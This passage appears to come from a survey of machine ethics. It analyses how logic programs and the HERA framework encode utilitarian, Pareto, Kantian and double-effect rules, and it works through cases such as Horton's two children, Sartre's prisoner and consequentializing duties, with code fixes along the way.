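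Suppose three actions fall under one rule and have weights of −5, −5 and 8. Their sum is −2, so all three should be impermissible. The program stores −5 only once, so it calculates −5 + 8 = 3 and permits them all. With weights of 5, 5 and −8, the true sum is 2, but the program gets −3 and forbids all three. The error doesn't appear in the doctor's example because its three treatments have different totals under both modalities.

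To repair the program, the programmer has to include the action in the record:

```
entry(R,A,N)   :- instance(A,R), total(A,N).
ruleTotal(R,N) :- rule(R), number(N), N = #sum[entry(R,A,M)=M].
```

In the syntax of newer solvers, the sum must also list the action alongside the weight, as in `#sum{M,A : entry(R,A,M)}`, or equal weights will again be counted only once.

The condition `number(N)` can cause another mistake, because the program gives an action or rule a total only if that total is among the numbers the programmer declared. If these run from −100 to 100, an action whose consequences add up to −150 gets no total. The solver then can't derive that the total is negative, so the action passes the benefits test by default, even though an action with a total of −90 would fail.

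### Using only the signs of the weights

Lindner and colleagues include a principle in HERA that avoids sums. It takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and permits every option that no other option dominates. Option v dominates option w if

1. v has every good consequence that w has,
2. w has every bad consequence that v has, and
3. v has a good consequence that w lacks, or w has a bad consequence that v lacks.

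A consequence is good if its weight is positive and bad if its weight is negative. The size of the weight makes no difference, so a modeller who can tell good from bad doesn't need to decide how many insults are as bad as a death. Where zero is set still matters, because moving it can turn a good consequence into a bad one.

In the boat dilemma, four people will drown if the crew does nothing. If the crew throws the heaviest of them overboard, that person still dies but the other three survive. Throwing the person overboard therefore dominates doing nothing, so doing nothing is impermissible. In the trolley problem, neither option dominates the other, because the person on the side track survives only if the bystander leaves the switch alone. Both options are therefore permissible. The principle also permits the care robot either to lie to Mr Smith or to tell him the truth, since lying improves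 his health but gives him a false belief.

Because the principle ignores the size of consequences, it is extremely permissive. If saving a million people would bruise somebody's arm, the rescue doesn't dominate doing nothing, so the principle permits letting them all die. It would also permit all three of the doctor's treatments if the model lists each treatment's cures as a separate consequence.

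### Which patterns of verdicts can weights produce?

So far, the weights and the code have been open to revision. Some moral views, however, don't fit any fixed weights at all, and choice theory, the mathematical study of choosing from sets of options, provides a way to identify them. It uses conditions on how verdicts may change when options appear or disappear:

| Condition | What it requires |
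|---|---|
| Contraction (α) | A permissible option stays permissible when other options disappear |
| Expansion (β) | If two options are both permissible, then after new options appear, either both are still permissible or neither is |
| Union (γ) | An option that is permissible in each of several sets is also permissible when those sets are combined |

Any rule that permits exactly the options with the highest total satisfies all three conditions, provided each option's total stays the same whatever else is available. Contraction holds because if nothing in a set outweighs an option, nothing in a smaller set drawn from it does. Expansion holds because two options permissible in the same set must have equal totals, so anything that outweighs one also outweighs the other. The third condition holds because if nothing in any of several sets outweighs an option, nothing in the combined set does.

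Conversely, any verdicts that satisfy both contraction and expansion fit some assignment of weights, provided there are finitely many options and every set of them contains at least one that is permissible.

The program for rule utilitarianism violates contraction. Alpha is permissible when all three treatments are on the list, but if the programmer deletes Beta and Gamma, the rule's total falls to −5 and Alpha becomes impermissible. Strangely, the doctor may give Alpha only if there are better drugs to choose from.

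Some ordinary norms violate contraction for better reasons. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) discuss Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest who never takes the largest piece of cake. The guest may take the medium piece when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but not when the large piece is missing, because the medium one is then the largest. No fixed weights for the pieces give both results, since the medium piece would have to weigh at least as much as the small one in the first case and less in the second.

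One could defend the conditions by applying them only when a change in the options gives the agent no new information about the remaining ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* warn that it may be hard to identify those cases without relying on the conditions themselves, which would make the conditions immune to counterexamples. The restriction also doesn't exclude the guest's case, since the guest learns nothing new about the medium piece when the large one disappears.

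### Two children and a pair of arms

The philosopher Joe Horton described a more serious problem for fixed weights. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer, 2019) presents it as follows. Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by sacrificing your arms.

If saving one or both of two children would mean losing both your arms, doing nothing seems permissible because the loss is terrible. Saving only one child seems wrong, because you could save the other without losing anything more. But if you could save only one, either saving that child or doing nothing would be permissible. Parfit (1996) gave a similar example about saving one or both of a stranger's arms. He thought saving only one arm might still be heroic, but would also be "perverse".

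No maximised weights fit these judgments. Let w(nothing), w(one) and w(both) be the totals.

1. When the only options are doing nothing and saving one child, both are permissible. Neither outweighs the other, so w(nothing) = w(one).
2. When all three options are available, saving one child is impermissible, so some option has a total higher than w(one).
3. Doing nothing is still permissible, so no option has a total higher than w(nothing).
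4. From steps 2 and 3, w(nothing) > w(one), which contradicts step 1.

The proof assumes only that the totals don't change when saving both children becomes possible. It doesn't depend on how the program calculates the totals, so replacing addition with a more sophisticated formula wouldn't help. The judgments satisfy the contraction and union conditions but violate expansion.

A fixed cut-off, like the one in the benefits test, fails too, because if saving one child is above the cut-off when you can't save both, it is still above the cut-off when you can. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, explains why a cut-off that moves with the alternatives doesn't help. Saving one child seems at least as good as saving none, so any cut-off low enough to permit doing nothing would also permit saving one.

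HERA's Pareto principle gets every verdict right. Saving both children dominates saving one, but neither rescue dominates doing nothing, because you keep your arms only if you do nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences explains how this is possible. Choosing undominated options satisfies contraction and union, but it satisfies expansion only if the underlying ranking is transitive and complete. Pareto dominance is incomplete because it leaves many pairs of options unranked.

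The Pareto principle does less well in other cases. In a variant by Pummer, there are six children, and you can give up your arms to save either one of them or the other five. Saving the five doesn't dominate saving the one, because that child would die if you saved the five, so the principle permits saving only the one. Pummer thinks this is wrong, although he admits that the judgment is less intuitive than in Horton's case. The principle also permits leaving a child to drown if the rescue would ruin your shoes.

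A utilitarian can keep fixed weights by denying that you may do nothing. If two lives matter more than your arms, you have to save both children even if you lose your arms. This view is consistent, but it demands much more than most people think morality demands.

Horton's own solution makes your duty depend on your willingness to make the sacrifice. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you must save both, but if you aren't willing, you may save neither. A program could represent this by including the agent's willingness among the facts. Pummer objects that making the sacrifice would then never go beyond the call of duty, since anyone who makes it was willing to and so was required to. It also seems odd that if two people both keep their arms, only the one who was willing to lose them has done wrong.

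### Letting the options change the weights

Another response is to let an option's weight depend on the alternatives. Dietrich and List develop a general theory of this kind. They represent a moral theory's verdicts with a function that takes a situation and returns the set of permissible options. They explain these verdicts by specifying which properties of the options matter in each situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every other available option. Additive weights are a special case, in which each property has a number and the set with the larger sum weighs more.

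The properties can include relations to the other options, such as "is the largest piece available". A theory that counts this property as a reason against taking a piece of cake can explain the polite guest's choices.

Dietrich and List also discuss an example with three options, based on the work of Larry Temkin. The welfare numbers are theirs:

| Option | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Cure one young person of a terminal illness | 5,000 |
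| Save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment | 10,000 |
| Save several billion people from a very slight impairment | 15,000 |

Someone might choose the second option over the first, and the third over the second, because each choice produces more welfare. The same person might choose the first over the third because it seems disrespectful to let a person die to spare others a very slight impairment. These choices form a cycle, so no fixed weights fit them. Dietrich and List add the property of being disrespectful, which the third option has only when curing the young person is also possible.

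In a weighted-event model, the programmer could add a "disrespect" event with a weight of −11,000. The third option would then score 15,000 when the alternative is saving 10,000 people, but 4,000 when the alternative is the cure. With these scores, the model gives the right answer in all three pairwise choices. When all three options are available, the totals are 5,000, 10,000 and 4,000, so the agent should save the 10,000 people, a verdict that nobody programmed into the model. The 2017 framework could do this because its rules can compare simulations.

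Dietrich and List prove that this method can represent exactly those theories that satisfy one condition. Under this condition, an option must be permissible if, for each available rival, there is some situation where an option with the first option's properties is permissible even though an option with the rival's properties is available.

This condition is easy to meet. If the modeller may use any property, every possible set of verdicts satisfies it, because the modeller can use properties such as "being the medium piece when there are three pieces" and rank each permissible option above the impermissible ones in its own situation. That ranking would only restate the verdicts. The theorem is therefore informative only if there is some limit on which properties may count.

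Dietrich and List use an abstract example with the same structure as Horton's case to show what such a limit can rule out. If the only relevant properties are those each option has regardless of the alternatives, their method can reproduce the verdicts only with an intransitive weighing relation. Doing nothing ties with saving one child and with saving both, yet saving both outweighs saving one. Numerical totals can't represent this relation, because two totals that equal a third also equal each other.

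Seth Lazar and Christian Barry apply option-dependent reasons to Horton's case. According to Muñoz, they hold that the possibility of saving both children creates a new moral reason against saving only one, which makes saving only one morally worse than doing nothing. A program could represent this reason with an event called "needlessly leaving a child to die".

The penalty would fit the verdicts, but the model couldn't represent the rescue as heroic. Doing nothing is permissible whether the alternative is saving one child or saving both, so under maximisation all three options must have the same total before the penalty applies. Saving both children and losing your arms would then count as no better than doing nothing, and the second child's life would add nothing to the total. Dietrich and List set aside acts beyond the call of duty, though they suggest a second function that picks out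 what a saint or hero would choose.

Their work also implies that two theories may permit exactly the same options in every possible situation for different reasons. For example, one version of ethical egoism gives each person a different thing to care about (Ann's welfare for Ann, Bob's for Bob), while another gives everyone the same thing, "my own welfare". So even if a program's verdicts matched a wise person's in every case, its account of why the actions were right could still be wrong.

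### Separating reasons from permissions

Muñoz thinks Horton's case doesn't require reasons that change with the options. He gives each option two numbers. The first is the strength of the reasons for it, and the second is the strength of a prerogative, which can justify choosing an option without making it any better:

| | Do nothing | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
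| Prerogative | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An option is impermissible if the reasons for some alternative are stronger than its own reasons and prerogative combined. Doing nothing scores 1 + 10 = 11, more than the 10 for saving both children, so it is permissible. Saving one child scores only 5, so it is impermissible when you can save both and permissible when you can't. The model ranks saving both as the best option but does not make it compulsory.

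So there are better reasons to save one child, the wrong option here, than to do nothing, which is permissible. Muñoz thinks we should expect this if permissibility depends on two things instead of one, though many philosophers assume it can't happen.

However, two fixed numbers per option aren't enough when we add the promise from Frances Kamm's example. Suppose you can also keep a promise to meet a friend for lunch. You may break the promise to save a child, and you may keep it instead of giving up your arms, but you may not break it just to do nothing. Let R be an option's reasons and T its reasons and prerogative combined. Keeping the promise rules out doing nothing, and saving both children rules out saving one, so

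R(promise) > T(nothing)  and  R(both) > T(one).

Keeping the promise must not rule out saving one child, so R(promise) ≤ T(one). Putting these together gives

R(both) > T(one) ≥ R(promise) > T(nothing).

Saving both children therefore rules out doing nothing, and you have to give up your arms after all.

Muñoz solves this by making the prerogative depend on which two options we are comparing. You have a prerogative to do nothing rather than save the children, because you would lose your arms saving them. This prerogative doesn't cover doing nothing rather than keeping your promise to have lunch with a friend, since you can do that without losing your arms.

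A programmer could implement this by separating harms to the agent from the other reasons:

```
imp(A) :- reason(A,N), reason(B,M), selfHarm(A,G), selfHarm(B,H),
          M > N, M - N > H - G.
```

This makes `A` impermissible if the reasons for `B` are stronger than those for `A` and the difference is greater than any extra harm that `B` does to the agent. Suppose the reasons for keeping the promise have a strength of 3, losing your arms has a weight of 10, and the other reasons have Muñoz's numbers. The program then rules out doing nothing, because the reasons for keeping the promise are stronger by 2 and keeping it does you no extra harm. It also rules out saving one child, because the reasons for saving both are stronger by 5 and the harm to you is the same. Keeping the promise and saving both children are permissible. If you hadn't made a promise, doing nothing would be permissible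 too, because the reasons for saving both are stronger by 9, which is less than the harm of 10.

The modeller still has to choose the numbers. If a third child added another 5, the lead would be 14 and you would have to give up your arms. People who accept that there is a limit to what we may refuse to do for others may disagree about whether it comes at three children or three thousand. The approach also can't explain the polite guest, because comparing two options at a time always satisfies contraction. To explain the guest, the weights have to depend on which other options are available.

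### Advice for someone who won't do the best thing

Suppose you are willing to give up your arms to save one child, but you dislike the other and refuse to save both. A program that correctly identifies the permissible options will list doing nothing and saving both, but not saving only one. If you have ruled out saving both and follow the list, it seems you should let both children die.

Horton thinks this recommendation follows from a plausible principle, that we ought to do something permissible rather than something wrong. Pummer rejects the principle, using a more extreme case. One button saves a hundred children, and a second saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you will die in agony. You may press neither button, but it is wrong to press the first when you could press the second.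 Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who refuses to press the second button that they must let a hundred children die. Pummer thinks that if you aren't going to do the best thing, you may do the next best thing or nothing.

A program could reach this answer in Horton's case by deleting the option that the person refuses and running again. The new list would contain doing nothing and saving one child, as Pummer recommends. But deleting an option treats it as unavailable, and Pummer argues that refusing an option can be different from not having it. Suppose you can give up both your arms to save a child's left arm, or give them up to save that arm and another child's life. If the second option didn't exist, saving the arm might be generous, if strange. If it does exist and you refuse it, saving only the arm may be so disrespectful to the child you leave to die that you ought to do nothing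 instead. To give the right advice, a program would have to keep the refused option in its description of the situation while removing it from the list of things the person might do.

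## Rules about duties, means and intentions

Act utilitarianism permits Gamma when the doctor values helpfulness, even though 30 of the cures depend on organs from patients the drug killed. To represent the view of people who object to this, a program needs rules about how consequences come about.

### Three rules for the doctor

Berreby and colleagues wrote three deontological rules for their 2017 framework. With shorter names than the original, and without the code that keeps track of simulations and times, they look like this:

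```
imp(conduct,A) :- causes(A,kill).
imp(kant,A)    :- causes(A,E), involves(E,people), not aim(A,E).
imp(dde,A)     :- bad(A).
imp(dde,A)     :- causes(A,E1), causes(E1,E2), bad(E1), good(E2).
imp(dde,A)     :- imp(benCosts,A).
```

The first line is a code of conduct with one rule, a ban on killing like the one in the Ten Commandments. The second represents Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, which tells us never to treat people merely as a means but always also as ends in themselves. The last three lines represent the doctrine of double effect. They forbid any action that is bad in itself, has a bad consequence that leads to a good one, or has a negative total weight. As before, every other action is permissible.

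| Rule | Permissible by helpfulness | Permissible by the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | None | None |
| Kant's formula | None | None |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha and Beta |

The first two rules don't use the theory of the Good, so replacing it doesn't change which actions they permit. The code of conduct forbids all three treatments because each kills somebody. It would also forbid a treatment that cured 99 patients and killed one.

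Double effect forbids Gamma under both theories of the Good because 30 of its cures come from deaths. Beta kills 25 people, but none of those deaths helps anyone else, and its total is positive. Alpha fails the last condition by helpfulness, with a total of −5, but passes it by the right to life, with a total of 60.

The printed program would not produce exactly this table. Its last condition checks for a result from a rule called `benefitsCosts`, but the rule is named `benCosts`. The solver never finds that result, so Alpha passes even with a total of −5.

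The rule about means also forbids some actions because of their side effects. If Beta's 25 deaths freed hospital beds, and other patients recovered because of those beds, the program would forbid Beta because a bad event led to a good one, even though nobody chose Beta to free the beds. The programmer could prevent this by adding the condition `aim(A,E2)`, which requires the good event to be something the doctor is trying to achieve. The rule would still forbid Gamma, because the doctor's aim is to cure.

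### Why the Kant rule forbids side effects

The Kant rule makes an action impermissible if it leads to any event that involves people and isn't the action's aim. The doctor aims only to cure, so the deaths count against every treatment, and so does leaving patients as they were. A drug that cured 99 patients and did nothing for the hundredth would fail this test. So would a cure that cheered up the patient's family, unless the programmer listed that as an aim.

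The rule is also too lenient in some cases. An assassin who wants a victim dead, and whose action affects nobody else, satisfies the rule because the death is the aim.

Using someone as a means requires more than affecting them. What happens to that person has to contribute to what the agent wants, and the program already has the causal links it needs to check this:

```
imp(kant,A) :- causes(A,E1), involves(E1,people), not aim(A,E1),
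               causes(E1,E2), aim(A,E2).
```

This version forbids Gamma and permits Alpha and Beta. It still permits the assassin, and it would forbid taking a taxi, since the driver's work is a means to the passenger's arrival. Kant's formula allows taxis because it prohibits treating people *merely* as a means, and the driver has agreed to the trip for a fare. To represent that difference, a model must include facts about consent or about what the other person gains. Lindner and colleagues note a similar gap in HERA, whose models do not represent the people affected and so can't distinguish someone who is only harmed from someone who is also compensated.

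### Double effect in HERA

HERA has an explicit list of what the agent intends. This matters for a doctor who gives Beta because he wants 25 patients dead. The 2017 double-effect rule never consults the doctor's aims, so it permits Beta, but HERA forbids it if the modeller records the intention. Lindner and colleagues permit an action under the doctrine if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself does not have a negative weight.
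2. The agent intends no consequence with a negative weight.
3. The agent intends at least one consequence with a positive weight.
4. No consequence with a negative weight is a but-for cause of one with a positive weight.
5. The weights of the action's direct consequences, meaning those of which it is a but-for cause, add up to more than zero.

They apply these conditions, along with HERA's utilitarian and Pareto principles, to three dilemmas:

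| Option | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the switch | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Leave the switch | Impermissible | Permissible | Not applicable |
| Throw the man overboard | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Don't throw him | Impermissible | Impermissible | Not applicable |
| Lie to Mr Smith | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
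| Don't lie | Impermissible | Permissible | Not applicable |

In the trolley case, let p stand for pulling the switch, o for the death of the one person and f for the deaths of the five. The equations are o := p and f := ¬p. The bystander intends only that the five survive. If an intervention makes o false while p stays true, the five still survive, so the one death is not a means of saving them. The direct consequences add up to −1 + 5 = 4, and the action passes.

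The care robot's lie fails the fourth condition because something bad is a but-for cause of something good. The lie gives Mr Smith a false belief, which motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy. He wouldn't exercise without the false belief.

**The boat.** Let t stand for throwing the heaviest man overboard, s for the boat sinking, m for his death and r for the deaths of the other three. The equations are

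s := ¬t,  m := t ∨ s,  r := s.

The crew throws him overboard, so t (he is thrown) and m (he dies) are true. To test whether throwing him caused his death, HERA sets t to false. The boat then sinks (s becomes true) and he still dies, so m stays true. His death therefore isn't a direct consequence of throwing him. The fifth condition counts only the survival of the other three, which gives a total of 3.

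A better definition of cause would not change this verdict. If his death counted as a consequence, the total would be −1 + 3 = 2, which is still positive. His death would also not be a means, because in the equations the boat stays afloat when he leaves it, whether or not he dies. To get the opposite verdict, the modeller could add a variable for "the man is in the sea", give it a negative weight, and make the boat's survival depend on it. The crew would then be using something bad to achieve something good.

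Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and it also affects the version of the trolley problem in which a bystander pushes an onlooker off a bridge. If the modeller writes f := ¬o, so that the onlooker's death stops the train, the push is impermissible. If the modeller writes, more accurately, that the onlooker's body stops the train and that the collision kills him, his death becomes a side effect and the push is permissible. Causal reasoning alone doesn't settle which model to use, because someone has to decide whether being hit by the train is separate from being killed by it.

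The entries for refraining are also doubtful. In their table, Lindner and colleagues treat the doctrine as inapplicable to refraining, because refraining has no direct consequences in their models, but elsewhere they describe refraining from lying as permissible. Read literally, the five conditions make it impermissible. The third condition requires the agent to intend a good consequence, but an agent can only intend consequences that the action influences, so someone who refrains can't meet it. A robot that applied the conditions literally would be permitted neither to lie to Mr Smith nor to refrain from lying to him.

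### Sartre's prisoner

Icard and colleagues apply rules like these to speech. Their example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939), set in the Spanish Civil War. Falangist soldiers ask their prisoner Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house. In Icard and colleagues' simplified version, Pablo first lies that Ramon is in Madrid, then that he is in the cemetery. Ramon happens to be in the cemetery, and the soldiers kill him.

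The program classifies a statement as honest if it matches the speaker's beliefs and as true if it matches the facts. Icard and colleagues call "Madrid" an objective lie because it is dishonest and false, and "the cemetery" an erroneous lie because it is dishonest but true. The program treats anything Pablo doesn't believe as something he believes is false, so it can't represent a speaker who has no belief either way.

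A killing has a utility of −4 and a harm −3. The program applies the same causal rules twice, once to Pablo's beliefs and once to the facts. Icard and colleagues don't print every rule, but they list refusing to answer and giving an answer that isn't credible among the reasons for which the soldiers harm Pablo. With those reasons included, the totals are:

| Pablo's reply | What he expects | What would happen |
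|---|---|---|
| The family's house | Ramon dies: −4 | A futile search, and harm to Pablo: −3 |
| The cemetery | A futile search, and harm to Pablo: −3 | Ramon dies: −4 |
| Madrid, then escape | Nobody suffers: 0 | The soldiers don't believe him and harm him: −3 |
| Silence | Harm to Pablo: −3 | Harm to Pablo: −3 |

Icard and colleagues compare three kinds of theory. The first, consequentialism, permits the replies with the highest total. If the totals reflect what Pablo expects, only "Madrid" followed by an escape is permissible. If they reflect what would happen, "Madrid", silence and "the family's house" tie for the highest total and are all permissible, while "the cemetery" is not. Pablo may then say "the family's house", which he believes will get Ramon killed, because his belief is wrong.

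The second is a deontological theory with two absolute maxims, one against enabling a killing and one against dishonesty, which forbids both lies. When Icard and colleagues judge statements one at a time and assume that Pablo has no better alternative, the theory forbids everything he could say. Their program also lets him stay silent, which breaks neither maxim as they define them, but he must then accept the harm to himself.

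The third, which they call principialism, comes from Benjamin Constant. In 1796 Constant argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that a murderer looking for his victim has no such right. Kant replied the next year that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions, and that a liar is answerable for the harm if the lie turns out badly. Icard and colleagues write two versions of Constant's view. Both forbid Pablo to enable a killing and normally require honesty. The first excuses a lie if the listener is a murderer, and the second excuses it if honesty would have a lower expected total than the lie. Both versions permit both lies, the second because Pablo expects honesty to score −4, "the cemetery" −3 and "Madrid" 0.

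The second version depends on the sizes of the utilities. If the soldiers would respond to a futile search by harming Pablo and a cellmate, "the cemetery" would score −6, and that lie would no longer be excused. Someone who thinks a death is worse than two beatings would need different utilities.

Icard and colleagues then change the story twice without changing any rules. In the first variant, the soldiers really would believe "Madrid" and leave to search there, which gives Pablo time to escape. Principialism still permits both lies, and expected utility still permits only "Madrid", because it depends on Pablo's beliefs and the variant changes only the facts. Icard and colleagues present this variant as the point where the theories separate, but these two already disagreed in the original story. The change affects only the theory about actual consequences, under which "Madrid" now scores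 0 and beats every other reply.

Two of the theories do disagree about the second variant, in which Pablo is talking to a good friend who isn't "a murderer by nature" but has a private motive to kill Ramon. The first version of principialism now forbids the lie because its exception for murderers no longer applies. The second still permits it because honesty would lead to Ramon's death. This disagreement makes Constant's view look stranger than it is. In his example, the murderer forfeits the right to the truth by intending to kill, and a friend who is about to kill Ramon has that intention too. The theories disagree because the program records being a murderer as a trait of the listener.

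### Deriving duties instead of listing them

In all these systems, a programmer writes down that killing or dishonesty is wrong. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) tries to derive such duties from another of Kant's principles, the formula of universal law. The formula permits an action only if you can will that everybody act on your maxim, which consists of an action and its purpose.

Olson uses an interpretation on which the question is whether the action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose did the same. Let M be agent a's maxim, UL(M) its universal version and Γ the background facts. Then

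M is permissible if and only if Γ, Wills(a, M) and Wills(a, UL(M)) do not entail a contradiction.

In one example, Karli wants to get money for travel by falsely promising Jan that she will repay it. The background facts are that somebody else wants travel money too, that a promise gets you money only if the lender believes it, and that lenders believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. The proof then goes as follows:

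1. Suppose everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to get it.
2. Somebody else wants travel money, so there is at least one false promise.
3. Lenders therefore don't believe promises, and Karli's promise won't get her the money.
4. But as a rational agent, Karli can act on her maxim only if she takes her promise to be a way of getting the money.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible. Olson similarly proves that Karli may not murder a rival to secure a job, since a rival with the same maxim would murder her. She also may not adopt a policy of never helping anyone so that she has more leisure, because everyone needs help at some point to stay alive, and she has to be alive to will anything.

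The logic evaluates an action together with its purpose, so it can permit an action in one case and forbid it in another. Karli may not cut Jan with a knife to get a job, but a surgeon may cut a willing patient to save the patient's life, since surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did this. A rule against causing harm would need an exception for surgery.

The results depend heavily on the background facts. If lenders believe promises only when nobody makes false ones, a single liar makes every promise useless, and by the same proof even honest promises to repay are forbidden. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional lies and plans to add quantifiers such as "most". Conversely, without the fact about what lenders believe, no contradiction follows, and Karli is permitted to lie to Jan.

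The test also fails to rule out murder for some purposes. Karli might want Jan dead out of pure hatred, while nobody feels that way about Karli. Murder would still achieve this purpose if everyone with such a wish acted on it, so there is no contradiction. Olson points out a further difficulty: the verdict depends on how somebody describes the action. If Karli's maxim is to "destroy a collection of cells", the murder may pass. Choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement, so Olson's method reduces the moral input people must supply but may not eliminate it.

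### Turning duties into weights

If duties could be expressed as weights, a program wouldn't need separate rules for them. Philosophers call this kind of conversion consequentializing a theory, which means ranking outcomes so that the best one always comes from an action the theory permits.

One method is to give the action itself a weight. For the care robot, Lindner and colleagues suggest putting a weight of −1 on lying instead of on Mr Smith's false belief. The lie then fails the first condition of double effect, as it would with any negative weight, however much good it did. HERA's utilitarian formula adds up only consequences, so it ignores the −1 and the lie scores 5 instead of 4. To make lying count, the modeller has to add "somebody has lied" as a consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes this as the standard approach, in which an action's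 outcome includes everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, including the action itself.

This still doesn't reproduce some ordinary duties. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Most people think Abe should keep his promise. But if each broken promise has a weight of −1, keeping his scores −2 and breaking it scores −1, so Abe must break it. A larger penalty makes no difference, because it applies to all three promises.

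An infinite penalty doesn't work either, because both options then score minus infinity and Abe may do whatever he likes. Making the penalty relative to the agent helps. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, for example, translates an absolute ban on lying into an instruction to each agent to assign infinite disvalue to their own lies. Applied to promises, this gives infinite weight only to Abe's own promise when he decides, so he has to keep it.

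HERA and the 2017 framework use whole numbers, so they have no infinite weights, but a programmer can get the same effect by comparing the agent's own violations first:

```
imp(A) :- own(A,N), own(B,M), N > M.
imp(A) :- own(A,N), own(B,N), total(A,X), total(B,Y), X < Y.
```

Here `own(A,N)` means that the agent violates `N` duties by choosing `A`. Consequences matter only when two options involve the same number of violations. Under this program, Abe should still break one promise today if that stops him from breaking two tomorrow. Anyone who thinks this is wrong has to make the values relative to time as well, for instance by counting only violations that are part of the present action.

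### Brown's limits

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that some theories resist this treatment whatever ranking we choose. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that an action is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a better world. A theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

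| Condition | What it requires | A theory that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | If two people could choose from the same worlds, the same choices are right for both | You may not violate a right, even to prevent others from violating more |
| No moral dilemmas | Something is always permissible | Absolute bans that can conflict |
| Dominance | If x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right when x is available | You may do anything at least 80% as good as the best option |

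The last condition is the least obvious, and a rule that permits any option at least 80% as good as the best one breaks it. Suppose three options produce 120, 100 and 80 units of well-being. The rule requires at least 96 units, so the option with 100 is right and the option with 80 is wrong. If we replace the best option with one that produces only 60, the rule requires only 80 units, and both are right. No single ranking can put the option with 100 above the option with 80 in the first case and level with it in the second. Brown shows that a principle very like HERA's Pareto principle also breaks this condition.

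Agent-relative rankings are the usual reply to the first condition. These rank pairs of a world and a person, so that "Abe breaks his promise, from Abe's position" ranks below "Bert and Carl break theirs, from Abe's position". Brown objects that many such rankings would fit the same theory. Nobody has to choose between a world from Abe's position and a world from Bert's, so we can rearrange those comparisons without changing any verdict. No single ranking is then the one that everyone ought to maximise. This is a good objection to the claim that there is one thing called "the good", but it shouldn't worry a programmer, who needs only one ranking that gives the right verdicts.

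The ban on dilemmas matters more in practice, because deontological programs produce dilemmas easily. If the hospital runs out of Beta and the doctor values helpfulness, double effect forbids both remaining treatments. But a program that permits the option with the highest total will always permit something, because a finite list of totals always has a maximum.

Defenders of consequentializing have two replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. James Dreier thinks that theories with dilemmas are implausible, so it doesn't matter if we can't translate them. Martin Peterson would use a cyclic ranking, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, so that every option has something above it. Numbers can't form a cycle, so this wouldn't help a system that calculates totals. A simpler solution is to stop maximising. If the programmer gives each violation a weight of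 −1 and forbids every option with a negative total, no option is permissible when every option violates a duty. Brown's proof doesn't rule this out because it is about maximising. Whether weights can represent a duty depends on the theory of the Right as well as on the weights.

Other defenders, whom the encyclopedia calls earnest consequentializers, don't need a perfect match. They want a theory more plausible than either utilitarianism or its traditional rivals, so they can give up a verdict that would require an absurd ranking. Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* goes further and treats deontology and act-consequentialism as compatible. On this view, deontology consists of restrictions that come from our duty to respect persons, and under act-consequentialism, agents should bring about whichever available world they ought to prefer.

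Critics object that even a perfect match would give the wrong reasons. Suppose the mafia will kill five people unless you kill one. Christopher Howard argues that a consequentialized theory forbids the killing because you ought to prefer to avoid killing anyone yourself, when the real reason is that your victim matters. Douglas Portmore answers that respect for the victim can explain why you ought to prefer the world in which you don't kill. That seems a fair defence of the theory, but a program would need to represent the respect as well as the preference. A robot that refuses to lie because the lie scores −11 can explain much less to Mr Smith than one that can point to the false belief it would be using.

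### When principles conflict

A program with several duties also needs a way to choose between them. The 2017 framework only reports each theory's verdict. Icard and colleagues write exceptions into the principles, so the duty of honesty does not apply when the listener is a murderer. This is precise, but somebody must foresee each exception.

Ranking the principles takes less foresight. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, propose a "deontic filter", which removes impermissible options before the machine looks for the most useful one. Each principle has a condition and a ranking of the options. The highest-ranked principle whose condition holds in a given situation determines which options remain. If several such principles share the highest rank, only the options that all of them allow remain. If they have no allowed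 option in common, the machine faces a dilemma. Baum and colleagues mention that it could instead keep any option that at least one of these principles allows, but they leave open what to do in a true dilemma.

Baum and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that looks after three patients and has to recharge its battery. One patient needs resuscitation now, but helping would drain the battery, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later. Recharging first might save more lives on average. Baum and colleagues think the robot should help the first patient anyway, partly because people would lose trust in a robot that turned around and left. Their filter therefore requires the robot to answer every urgent request. If a request isn't urgent and the battery is too low to serve it and return, the robot has to recharge. In all other cases it may do either, and it chooses the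 option with the higher expected usefulness.

As defined, the filter uses only the highest-ranked principle that applies. For example, the robot might be able to resuscitate the patient silently, do so while falsely assuring the family that nothing is wrong, or go and recharge. The principle about urgent requests rules out recharging. A lower-ranked principle of honesty would rule out the false assurance, but the filter doesn't apply it, so the robot may lie if lying is more useful. The programmer could fix this by applying the principles in order of rank, each to the options that the previous ones left, and skipping any principle that would leave none.

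The filter also requires the robot to know how urgent each request is, but Baum and colleagues give it only probabilities, because patients who could state a priority might always choose the highest.

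## Judging plans and uncertain outcomes

The rules described so far judge one choice at a time, and most assume that the outcome of each choice is known. A robot working in a hospital or warehouse has to put many actions in order, and it can rarely predict all their results.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

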